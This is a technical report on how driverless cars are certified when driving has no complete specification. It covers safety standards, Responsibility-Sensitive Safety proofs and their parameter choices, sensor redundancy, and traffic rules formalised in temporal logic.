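# Certifying Autonomous Vehicles When Humans Cannot Fully Check the Specification

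## Why the driving task has no complete specification

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, without a human watching, within stated limits. These limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. A robotaxi's ODD might cover the streets of one city at up to 70 km/h, day and night, but not in snow.

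Certifying a vehicle means formally vouching that it is fit for public roads. Brakes, tyres and headlamps have written requirements, with a test for each. Nobody has such a list for driving itself, so the people who certify driverless cars judge them on other evidence: proofs against formal rules, scenario tests, comparison with a model human driver, crash statistics, accident investigations, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

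### Who vouches for a car

The European Union uses type approval, under which an authority tests a vehicle and approves it before anyone may sell it. The United States uses self-certification, under which the maker declares that the vehicle meets every applicable federal safety standard, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issues no approvals, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). After certification, NHTSA can test vehicles for compliance, as it has since 1968, investigate defects, and require recalls. American law also requires every federal standard to "be stated in objective terms", which is easier to do for a headlamp than for a lane change.

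Neither route settles what good driving is. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for ADSs. Their benchmark is driving at least as well as a competent human driver, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The version written for type approval takes effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, according to a United Nations notification (2026). In March 2026 the United States had no federal regulation of ADSs, according to Sidley. In September the US Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for "automated vehicle competency" (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*).

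Under either system, engineers keep two checks apart. Both start from the specification, which states in words or formal notation what the system must and must not do. Verification is checking whether the system meets its specification, while validation is checking whether the specification and the system meet the real need. A car that brakes exactly when its specification requires passes verification, even if that is too late.

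### What ISO 26262 covers

ISO 26262, the older of the two main safety standards for car electronics, addresses malfunctions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out its definitions. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and it is unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. Harm means physical injury to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent.

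Engineers start from hazards and work down to tests. Suppose an emergency braking system could brake hard at motorway speed for no reason. Engineers rate that hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well a driver could control the outcome. These ratings determine how strict the development process has to be. Engineers then set a safety goal, that the car must not brake hard without cause, and derive requirements for parts from it. For example, two independent sensors must agree before the brakes apply full pressure. Each requirement gets a test, such as feeding a false signal into one sensor and checking that the car does not brake. Engineers draw the process as a V, with goals and requirements descending on the left and the matching tests rising on the right.

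This works well enough for ordinary car electronics. The controllability rating doesn't fit a driverless car, however, because nobody is at the wheel. The deeper problem is that the definitions rest, according to Koopman and Widen, on the assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) distinguishes functional safety, meaning that hardware and software run without faults, from nominal safety, meaning that the driving decisions are safe when there are no faults. A car can run without faults and still make the unsafe decision to pull out in front of a lorry. Koopman and Widen list among their safety problems an American recall of a driving automation system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The system had not malfunctioned, because its makers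 had programmed it to do this.

Regulators have also confused unsafe driving behaviour with electronic failure. German rules require an automated car to keep at least three seconds from a potential collision at intersections, or its maker to carry out a systematic safety evaluation. Under the rules, an evaluation that follows ISO 26262 is presumed adequate. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the wrong standard, because it covers failures of electronic parts, and a car can leave too small a time margin without any such failure.

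### A row of parked vehicles

Once driving decisions come into scope, three problems make it hard to derive tests from a goal step by step. Nobody can write the full requirement, because the legal standard is "reasonable care". Nobody can tell by reading a formal rule whether it matches what people mean. And nobody can test every situation a rule covers.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) analyses an automated car approaching a row of parked vehicles on a straight city street with one lane each way. A pedestrian is about to step into the road from between two of the parked vehicles. This is a scenario, a described course of traffic events, which can be general, as here, or give exact speeds and distances. The hazard is injury to the pedestrian. The hazardous behaviour is staying in lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. The safety goal is to prevent collisions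 with vulnerable road users.

Taken literally, the safety goal would make the car crawl down every street with parked cars on it, so it does not work as a requirement for how fast the car may go. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², a hard stop on dry asphalt. From a speed of *v* metres per second, it stops after 0.5*v* + *v*²/16 metres, which is 19 metres from 50 km/h and about 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. To stop for someone who appears 3 metres ahead, the car can go no faster than 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. For someone who appears 1 metre ahead, the limit is 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace.

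Human drivers don't do this, and the law doesn't require them to. They ease off a little, move over if the other lane is free, and slow down more when a ball rolls out or a school is letting out. Tort law, which deals with compensation for injury, covers all this with a duty to exercise reasonable care, and a court decides afterwards whether a driver met it. German traffic law has a general duty of careful and considerate driving, and Nolte and colleagues observe in their review of regulation that it often takes a court case to settle whether that duty applies to a given situation. This is a constant legal risk for a developer, who has to choose the speed years earlier. Extreme caution doesn't solve the problem either, because a car that crawls doesn't provide the mobility people bought it for.

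The same review finds no outright definition of "safety" or "risk" in the UN, EU, German or British texts. The UN and EU texts call a risk unreasonable when it exceeds that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", so someone must still determine what a competent and careful driver would do beside the parked cars. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance on the new UN regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Each company seeking approval would have to work out what the standard requires and explain how it did so and how it applies the standard, and approaches could differ.

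A manufacturer can fill a gap in the specification with a formal rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances and responses, meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. The first of their three goals was for the rules to match how humans interpret the law. It is the only one of the three that mathematics cannot confirm, because the human interpretation is in people's heads.

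A small invented rule shows how hard the comparison is: *Beside any hidden area, the car must travel slowly enough to halt before a pedestrian walking out at 2 m/s could reach its path.* Most readers would probably accept this rule, but it forbids the car from passing parked vehicles with one metre of clearance. The pedestrian crosses that metre in half a second, which is the car's entire reaction time, so the only speed that satisfies the rule is zero.

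An engineer who notices this might lower the assumed walking speed to 1 m/s. The car then has half a second left for braking, enough to stop from 4 m/s, so the rule lets it pass at 14 km/h. But adults commonly walk at around 1.4 m/s, so the revised rule does not protect most adults, or a running child. Engineers could verify, with a sound proof, that software obeys either version, but the rule would still fail validation. A minute's arithmetic exposes the fault in this one-sentence rule. Faults are harder to find in rules for a whole city's traffic, which are much longer and have clauses that interact.

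Even a good rule covers more situations than anyone can test. The parked-vehicle scene can vary in at least eight ways: the car's speed, the gap between the vehicles, the height of the vehicle hiding the pedestrian, the pedestrian's height, walking speed and moment of stepping out, the light, and the grip of the road. With ten values for each of these eight, there are 100 million combinations. One simulator running in real time would need about 32 years to test them all at ten seconds each, though a thousand simulators would need less than two weeks.

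Running that many tests is feasible. The bigger problem is that the grid includes only what its designers thought to vary. It omits scooters, dogs on long leads and people kneeling to change a tyre. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a pass supports a claim about similar scenarios only if performance generalises, and they consider the arguments for that weak even when engineers take care not to tune the car to the test.

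### Perception without a definition

The rule about hidden areas also depends on the car being able to recognise a pedestrian. In a modern ADS, a neural network does this. Engineers train it on a large set of labelled images and never write down what a pedestrian is.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) asks, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" The difficulty predates neural networks. Human categories like "pedestrian" are hard to define by necessary and sufficient conditions, and people convey them partly through examples. Yet the left arm of the V model assumes that engineers have fully specified each component, so that they can check each refinement against the level above. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) rejects the training set as a substitute for the missing specification. Training fits the network to its examples, so the network will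 agree with them as far as the model and learning algorithm allow, and that agreement cannot serve as an independent check. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that without a full specification, nobody can fully verify perception, and tests of it remain incomplete.

Software can catch some errors without a definition of a pedestrian. One way is to use a partial specification. If a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, to take an example from *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, software can reject any taller detection. Another way, which the same paper suggests, is to run several recognisers, each with a different model and training set, and treat disagreement as a warning.

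Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble comes from machine learning. Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee". Nolte, Salem and colleagues answer that the open world had already caused much of the problem. In their parked-vehicle analysis, the root fault is that the specification omitted hidden areas, and a car running entirely on hand-written code would also hit the pedestrian. They seem right about that case, but learning still makes the fault harder to repair. With hand-written code, engineers could add the missing concept as a rule. With a learned system, they have to require labelled hidden areas in the training data and then find out what the network learned from them. This is difficult because these networks can have up to trillions of parameters, and a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal.

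### Known and unknown scenarios

The car industry's main answer to faults of this kind is a second standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but was inadequately specified or isn't capable enough. The standard distinguishes an insufficiency of specification, such as the omission of hidden areas, from a performance insufficiency, such as a camera that is blinded by low sun. Either can have no effect until a triggering condition occurs, which in the parked-car example is a pedestrian in the hidden area.

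ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four groups, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. A pedestrian crossing in plain view is a known and safe scenario if the car handles it well. A hidden pedestrian is a known and unsafe scenario if the developers have identified it but the car still drives too fast. The same scenario was unknown and unsafe before anyone thought of hidden areas. Unknown and safe scenarios are those the developers never considered but the car would handle safely.

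*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the different work that known and unknown unsafe scenarios require. For known ones, developers evaluate the risk explicitly and change the design until the risk is acceptable. For unknown ones, they need statistical testing to show with sufficient confidence that the remaining risk is low enough. The number of scenarios in a group is a poor measure of its danger, because a few frequent and severe scenarios can pose more risk than thousands of others.

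This scheme is more realistic than a checklist of requirements because it has a category for what the developers missed, but it doesn't measure how much they missed. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating residual risk. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behavior", although ISO 21448's definition of a hazard depends on the term. Koopman and Widen object that the standard still presumes developers can reach a complete-enough specification before the cars go on the road. However, the standard requires makers to define, before release, a process for monitoring cars in use, so a newly discovered hazard or a change in traffic law can reopen a risk evaluation that the car had already passed.

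## Proof that a car obeys formal safety rules

A proof can cover every combination of speeds and gaps at once, which no set of tests can do. RSS is the best-known attempt to use one for driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out to prove that a driverless car never causes a crash as long as other road users behave within stated limits. They ruled out the stronger claim that it will never be in a crash, because a car on a motorway with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides cannot stop any of them from hitting it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is not to drive.

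The limits come from the duty of care. A driver who allowed for everything that others could physically do would be unable to drive, so people make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. RSS turns these assumptions into numbers. It starts from five common-sense rules, which Mobileye still publishes in much the same form:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
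3. Treat right of way as something that others give you and that you cannot simply take.
4. Drive cautiously where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

### The distance to the car ahead

The simplest case is two cars driving in the same direction in a single lane. In the RSS worst case, the leader suddenly brakes at the maximum rate assumed for it. The follower accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate or harder until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap that keeps the cars from touching.

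Let the follower's speed be *v* and the leader's *u*. The follower's response time is *t*, and its maximum acceleration during that time is *a*. The follower is guaranteed to brake at *b* or harder, and the leader is assumed to brake no harder than *B*.

During the response time the follower covers *vt* at its original speed, plus ½*at*² because it is accelerating. Its speed is then *v* + *at*. A car that brakes at a constant rate *b* from a speed *w* needs *w*²/(2*b*) to stop, so the follower needs another (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*). The leader travels *u*²/(2*B*) before it stops, and the follower can use that stretch of road too. The safe distance is therefore

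*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated safe following distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), where the follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 0.3 g (1 g is 9.81 m/s²) during that time. Suppose the leader can brake at 1.0 g and the follower at 0.6 g. During the response time, the follower travels up to 12.9 metres and reaches 26.5 m/s. It then needs another 59.5 metres to brake, for a total of 72.4 metres. The leader stops in 31.9 metres, so the follower must start at least 40.5 metres behind, a gap of 1.6 seconds, to avoid a collision.

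If the follower is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, its braking distance rises to 714 metres and the safe distance to 695.3 metres. The two-second rule gives 50 metres in both cases.

### Why a proper response is enough

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The follower's response time starts at that moment, and until it ends the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still and the gap is too short, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this the proper response.

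They prove by induction that a car which always responds properly never hits the car ahead. An induction proves a starting case, then shows that each case leads to the next. The starting case is the moment the follower sets off, which it may do only when the gap is safe. There can be no crash while the gap stays safe, because a gap must become shorter than the safe distance before it can shrink to nothing. At the instant the gap starts to become shorter than that, it equals the safe distance, and the formula for that distance already allows for the hardest braking the leader is assumed capable of. The follower therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the leader. A stopped follower waits for a safe gap before setting off, so in both cases the argument starts again once the gap is safe.

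The proof covers every speed, gap and pattern of braking up to *B*, on a journey of any length. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), the crucial feature of such a rule is that it reduces future safety to a condition that software can check from current speeds and positions.

In traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each neighbouring vehicle and obeys the strictest. This method would fail if the basic rules ever required a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that a car should accelerate a little when another vehicle approaches fast from behind, as a human driver might. The car could then have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one in front, and the proof would have to consider all the vehicles together. RSS has no such rule, so the need for a manageable proof has affected what RSS requires of a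 car.

### A condition missing from the lemma

The proof of the distance formula relies on the follower braking less hard than the leader (*b* < *B*), but the lemma that states the formula omits this assumption. Koopman and colleagues found the resulting problem while calculating a table of distances and simulating the two cars. The formula compares only the cars' stopping positions, but if the follower has better brakes, the cars can be closest while both are still moving.

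Suppose the leader can brake at only 0.3 g, as a heavily loaded lorry might, and the follower at 0.6 g, with everything else as before. The leader needs 106 metres to stop and the follower 72, so the formula gives minus 34 metres, which counts as zero. The formula would therefore let the follower drive with its bumper touching the leader's. But during the half-second response time, the follower speeds up to 26.5 m/s while the leader slows to 23.5 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 0.7 metres. The follower then has to brake harder than the leader for a second to match its speed, and the gap shrinks by another 1.5 metres. Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula takes the larger of the original distance and the sum of these two reductions, which here is 2.2 metres.

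A follower that kept one metre would hit the leader at a relative speed of about 10 km/h. The error is harmless as long as engineers assume every leader can brake very hard. The 40.5 metres that are safe behind a leader braking at 1.0 g are more than enough behind one that manages 0.3 g. The original formula fails when engineers adjust *B* to suit a leader with poor brakes, or give a robotic car a higher *b* than the *B* assumed for everyone else.

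Hasuo writes the missing condition into the theorem and calls it "crucial". In that version *b* is the hardest comfortable braking and *B* is emergency braking, so the condition holds almost automatically. Hasuo also wanted computers to check such proofs. In 2022 the existing RSS proofs were ordinary mathematics on paper, and researchers who had tried to mechanise them had found no suitable fully automatic tool. Hasuo recommended interactive provers, in which a person guides the proof and the program checks each step. Such a program would have exposed the gap in the lemma, because it rejects any step that depends on an unstated condition.

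### Cutting in, junctions and hidden pedestrians

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, because they cannot collide otherwise. The sideways distance is safe if a small margin would remain after both cars accelerated towards each other for the response time and then slowed their sideways movement at a minimum rate. Whichever distance became unsafe last determines the response. A car that drifts towards one beside it must stop drifting, and a car following another must brake when the gap between them shrinks.

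At a junction, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other road. A car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction, if it has room to do so. When another driver breaks these rules and a crash is coming, the car must look for a manoeuvre that would avoid the crash, assuming the other driver continues as before. It must carry out that manoeuvre if doing so does not endanger anyone else.

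The rule on limited visibility applies to the row of parked vehicles. RSS lets the car assume that hidden road users stay below a speed limit, which can depend on the place. The walking speed in the invented rule about hidden areas is such a limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a child behind a parked car, where the self-driving car may assume that the child will not cut in front of it. If the child does, the car must respond as soon as the child is visible, but it could still hit the child without breaking any rule. The theorem would still be true, because it applies only where the assumption holds.

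Under RSS, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible for a crash, but when an object was hidden, sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind has no room to swerve and hits that vehicle. The driver behind was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead, and the car that swerved was not in the crash. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) also argues that the scheme gives doubtful answers when a driver departs from the proper response and someone else benefits.

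Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules. Nvidia's rival model, the Safety Force Field, similarly guarantees only that a car does not contribute to an unsafe situation (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*). Collisions would disappear only if everyone else offered the same guarantee.

### Who chooses the numbers

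The proofs hold only while road users stay within the assumed limits, so the values chosen for those limits matter a great deal. The distances below come from Koopman and colleagues and are for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, where the lead car can brake at 1.0 g. The traffic figures are for a full lane of 4.5-metre cars, each keeping exactly the safe distance.

| Follower's guaranteed braking | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
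|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 695.3 m | 27.8 s | 130 |
| 0.1 g | 338.2 m | 13.5 s | 260 |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m | 4.0 s | 860 |
| 0.4 g | 70.3 m | 2.8 s | 1,200 |
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m | 1.6 s | 2,000 |

A cautious assumption about the leader's braking also reduces the lane's capacity. If the follower assumes that the leader could stop instantly, it has to stay the full 72.4 metres behind even on a dry road, and the lane carries fewer than 1,200 cars an hour. If the follower instead assumes that the leader brakes at 0.7 g at most, it can close up to 26.9 metres, but it will hit the leader at about 46 km/h if the leader then brakes at 1.0 g. The proof does not apply to that crash because its assumption was false.

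Mathematics cannot establish which value is right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these determine what each driver may assume about the others. Germany has set one of them. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), an engineering association that writes technical standards, German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², or about 1.0 g. IEEE's working group knew of only one other such number in regulation at the time, the 5 m/s² threshold above which a UN rule for automated lane keeping counts braking as an emergency manoeuvre.

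Engineers can also take values from recorded human driving. Xu, Wang and Wu calibrated RSS on data from a naturalistic driving study, which records people on their ordinary trips. Hasuo quotes example values from their work: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. At 25 m/s these give a safe distance of about 50 metres, the same as the two-second rule. But calibration measures what drivers do, and many follow too closely, so a model that fits them well will allow gaps that are too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that drivers at 30 m/s commonly keep much less than 45 metres from the car ahead.

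The standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, specifies which assumptions a safety model must make about other road users, but leaves the values as symbols without numbers. For each of a set of common situations, it lists the features of other people's behaviour that the model must assume limits on. These include the maximum braking of a vehicle ahead, and the maximum sideways speed and acceleration of a cyclist alongside. The limits must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", without specifying a minimum rate.

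That allows a wide range of values, as the working group's own review of pedestrian speeds shows. Studies of crosswalks reported average speeds of 1.5 and 1.9 m/s. One study that included jaywalkers recorded a maximum of 4.6 m/s, and the highest running speed in the review was 12.4 m/s, about Usain Bolt's top speed. A car that assumed pedestrians might run at 12.4 m/s could not pass a pavement with people on it at any useful speed.

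IEEE 2846 remains in force. IEEE (2026) reported in May that it had approved an amendment, 2846a, which extends the standard to more situations and road users, with formal publication due in the summer. A companion document, IEEE 3321, has been available since April 2025 and explains how to apply the standard's assumptions and work towards values for a particular ODD. The working group's eight voting members are Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox, and do not include Mobileye.

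### Ice, bends and small regions

One set of values cannot suit a whole ODD, because braking also depends on the road and the condition of the car. Koopman and colleagues work through the physics in research funded by Intel, Mobileye's owner. Cornering, for example, uses some of the grip available for braking. A car that takes a bend of 200 metres' radius at 25 m/s needs 3.1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so if its tyres can supply 7 m/s² in total, only about 6.3 is left for braking. A downhill slope, worn tread, hot brakes or a puddle reduces it further. The follower has even less information about the leader's braking than about its own. The leader's owner may have fitted better brakes, and a falling boulder could stop the car faster than any brakes would. The two cars may also be on different surfaces. In snow, the leader's wheels can run in a cleared track while the follower's are on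 ice a few centimetres to the side.

If cars always allowed for the worst possible grip, slope and speed, they would keep the distance needed on an icy hill even on a warm summer day. Koopman and colleagues propose splitting the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a car is designed to drive in, into many small regions, each with its own limits on conditions such as grip, slope and speed. One region might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another might be any hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove the safe distance for the worst values within each region and can check it with a physical test. Another part of the software estimates which region the car is in from the weather, the map and sensor data. It can also switch to another region's limits early, for instance before the car reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

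The same method works for the parked vehicles. The software can treat a child running out as unlikely in the middle of the night, more likely when children are nearby, and very likely once a ball has rolled into the road. Each level of likelihood has its own region, with its own speed.

Koopman and colleagues keep probability out of the distance formula. If engineers used a statistical distribution of grip values, the formula would give a distance that is only probably long enough, and they would lose much of the benefit of a proof. Choosing a "worst" value that is only probably the worst would introduce the same uncertainty but hide it. Using small regions limits the uncertainty to whether the software has selected the right region.

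This is tidier, but it leaves considerable doubt. If the road is more slippery than the region allows, the proof does not apply. Switching between regions can also be dangerous, even when the software identifies the region correctly. Suppose a car is following at 40.5 metres on a dry road when the software correctly detects ice under its wheels. The safe distance jumps to 695.3 metres, so the induction no longer has a safe gap to start from. If the car ahead is still on dry road and brakes at that moment, the follower can slide into it despite having obeyed every rule. Koopman and colleagues accept that safety cannot be guaranteed in some situations, and they leave the mathematics of switching between regions for later work.

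### When the sensors are wrong

The formula uses the position and speed of the car ahead, but the following car has only its sensors' estimates of them. IEEE's working group leaves perception and prediction errors out of IEEE 2846, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues try to deal with them. They distinguish a miss, where the sensing system judges a dangerous situation safe, from a ghost, where it detects a danger that isn't there and the car may brake hard in front of someone. They want at most about one such error in a billion hours. Confirming that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving.

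The proposed solution is to build three sensing subsystems on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and use the majority result. If each subsystem has a probability *p* of each kind of error in an hour, and the errors are independent, the probability that a given pair makes the same kind of error together is *p*². There are three pairs and two kinds of error, so the total is at most 6*p*². If *p* is one in 100,000, the total is at most 0.6 per billion hours, which is within the target. Engineers then need on the order of 100,000 hours of data for each subsystem.

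This argument depends on the subsystems' errors being nearly independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that they are, because the sensors fail in different ways. Bad weather affects a camera but not radar, and stray metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to confuse a camera. Fog can make a camera miss an object, whereas it tends to make lidar report one that doesn't exist. This reasoning is plausible, but it is not a measurement. Suppose that for each pair of subsystems, one miss in a hundred happens to both at once. The combined system could then miss up to 300 times as often as the target allows. The test data would probably not reveal this, because each subsystem would miss only about once in 100,000 hours, and a given pair would share a miss only about once in ten million hours.

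Other researchers have made RSS rules tolerant of measurement errors, and Hasuo suggests that the software could also use a neural network's confidence scores or check for disagreement between sensors. A wider margin can compensate for an error of a few metres in the position of the car ahead, but not for the network's failure to detect a pedestrian.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, estimate accident rates instead of trying to prove that there will be no accidents. Their model divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is fast or slow, in an intersection or between intersections, and braking for a hazard or not. They took the transition rates between these states from recorded human driving, and added the probabilities that the car detects a hazard in time, detects it late or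 misses it. They observe that none of the various safety concepts for perception and driving decisions guarantees freedom from accidents.

### From the rules to a working car

A proof about the rules does not show that a car obeys them. Driving software is complex and partly learned, and Hasuo considers it hard to prove that such software always obeys RSS. The simplex architecture avoids the need for that proof. A complex controller drives most of the time and handles comfort and progress as well as safety. A simpler module monitors the RSS conditions, and when they are about to fail, it hands control to a basic controller that carries out the proper response. Once the gap is safe, the complex controller takes over again. Engineers need proofs only about the monitor and the basic controller, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

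However, researchers have to write and prove the rules separately for each kind of traffic situation. The proof for a single lane does not cover a car cutting in or crossing, and Hasuo expects a comprehensive set of rules to take enormous effort. Where there is no rule, the complex controller drives without a proven guarantee of safety. Hasuo is still optimistic, arguing that a proven rule stays proven for decades and the collection can only grow. The missing condition in the original lemma is a reason to have a computer check each rule before adding it.

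Intel and Mobileye were running RSS in a test fleet of fully automated vehicles by 2019, according to Koopman and colleagues. Mobileye also cites a 2019 Chinese industry standard based on RSS, but its description of RSS doesn't mention any vehicle on sale that runs it. Recent research often uses RSS as a benchmark. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses it to generate difficult test scenarios. Because RSS distances are deliberately conservative, *ScenePilot* also calculates a shorter distance for cars that react instantly and brake as hard as physics allows. In the example with braking at 0.6 g and 1.0 g, that distance would be 21 metres instead of 40.5. A car following at a distance between the two would violate RSS, but a perfect driver could still avoid a crash. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats RSS thresholds as one option for measuring a car's safety margin. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive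 Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the model to driving services that run outside the vehicle.

### What a proof settles

An RSS proof covers every situation to which a rule applies, such as every combination of speed, gap and braking behind another car, so nobody has to test each one. This holds at least for the decisions the car makes when its sensors are right. The proof does not supply the rules that are still unwritten, and it cannot show that a rule matches what people mean by careful driving. For example, it is a theorem that the rule for following another car prevents collisions, but Hasuo writes that it is not a theorem "in a rigorous sense" that the rule respects the five common-sense rules, because those are informal. The proof also cannot settle whether a careful driver may assume that a hidden child will stay behind the parked car.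 Lawmakers, regulators and courts have to decide that before engineers can set the parameters.

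## Traffic law written as rules a computer can check

A car that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction endangers nobody and can satisfy RSS, but it breaks the law. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, points out that RSS has no legal basis because its rules don't come from any national law. Some researchers instead start from the traffic code and rewrite it in a notation that software can check.

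Most traffic rules written for computers to check use temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at, before or after a given time. It adds operators such as "always", "until" and "at some earlier time" to the "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" of ordinary logic. Software treats a drive as a series of snapshots, works out which statements are true in each one, and reports any snapshot that breaks a rule. Linear temporal logic can express only the order of events, while metric temporal logic can also express durations, such as a requirement that a car stand still for three seconds.

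### Translating one rule

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations requires a driver, "as a rule", to keep "a sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, enough to stop safely if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops (translation used in Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*).

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translate this rule in four steps. They collect the legal sources, which include court decisions and a legal commentary as well as the regulations. They restate the rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it. They define each term using measured positions and speeds, and finally they combine the terms into a formula. In words, the formula is:

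*Always: if another vehicle is in the same lane, and is in front, and did not start cutting in during the last 3 seconds, then the car keeps a safe distance from it.*

Every part of this involves a choice. Two vehicles are "in the same lane" if they both overlap the same lane, so a lorry straddling a line is in two lanes at once. The three seconds' grace after a cut-in is the researchers' own figure. The safe-distance formula matches the one in RSS, except that it assumes the car does not accelerate while reacting. Maierhofer and colleagues set the reaction time at 0.3 seconds, the car's braking at 10 m/s² and the leader's at 10.5 m/s².

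With both vehicles at 25 m/s, that gives 9 metres, about two car lengths. A human driving that close would be tailgating, although a computer with excellent brakes might stop in time. If only the reaction time changes, to the 1 second that Esterle and colleagues use, the distance is 26.5 metres. The RSS example for a dry road gave 40.5 metres at the same speed. The statute requires only that the distance be "sufficient".

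Other rules need similar choices:

| Requirement or term in the law | Test in the formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed | At least 10 km/h faster | Esterle and colleagues |
| Don't speed up while being overtaken | No acceleration above 0.5 m/s² when a vehicle on the left is near, meaning within 3 m | Esterle and colleagues |
| Dense traffic | Eight or more vehicles within 20 m | Esterle and colleagues |
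| Stop at a stop sign | Stand still for 3 s within 1 m of the line | Maierhofer and colleagues (junctions) |

The 10 km/h figure comes from a court ruling about lorries, which Esterle and colleagues apply to cars because they found no other value. They also define "near" in two ways, as 3 metres for a car that someone is overtaking and 5 metres where two lanes merge.

The German regulations also restrict unnecessary braking. In the formal version, a car with no vehicle ahead may not brake harder than 2 m/s². A car that brakes harder than that for a tyre in an otherwise empty lane therefore breaks the rule, because only a vehicle counts as a reason to brake that hard.

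The printed formula also has a mistake in its definition of unnecessary braking, which takes the form "if the car is braking, then ...". In logic, such a statement is true whenever its first half is false, so every car that is not braking counts as braking unnecessarily. Replacing "if ... then" with "and" fixes this. The researchers' software must have used something closer to the intended rule, because about 95% of the vehicles they checked passed.

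### A van in the way

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a city lane, and the only way past crosses a solid white line. Three rules apply: don't hit anything, don't cross a solid line, and don't block the road. If a program treats these as a flat list in which every rule must hold, it has no permitted option, because waiting breaks the third rule and passing breaks the second. Choosing the option with the fewest violations doesn't help, because waiting and passing each break one rule, and this method would also treat hitting a cyclist as no worse than crossing a line.

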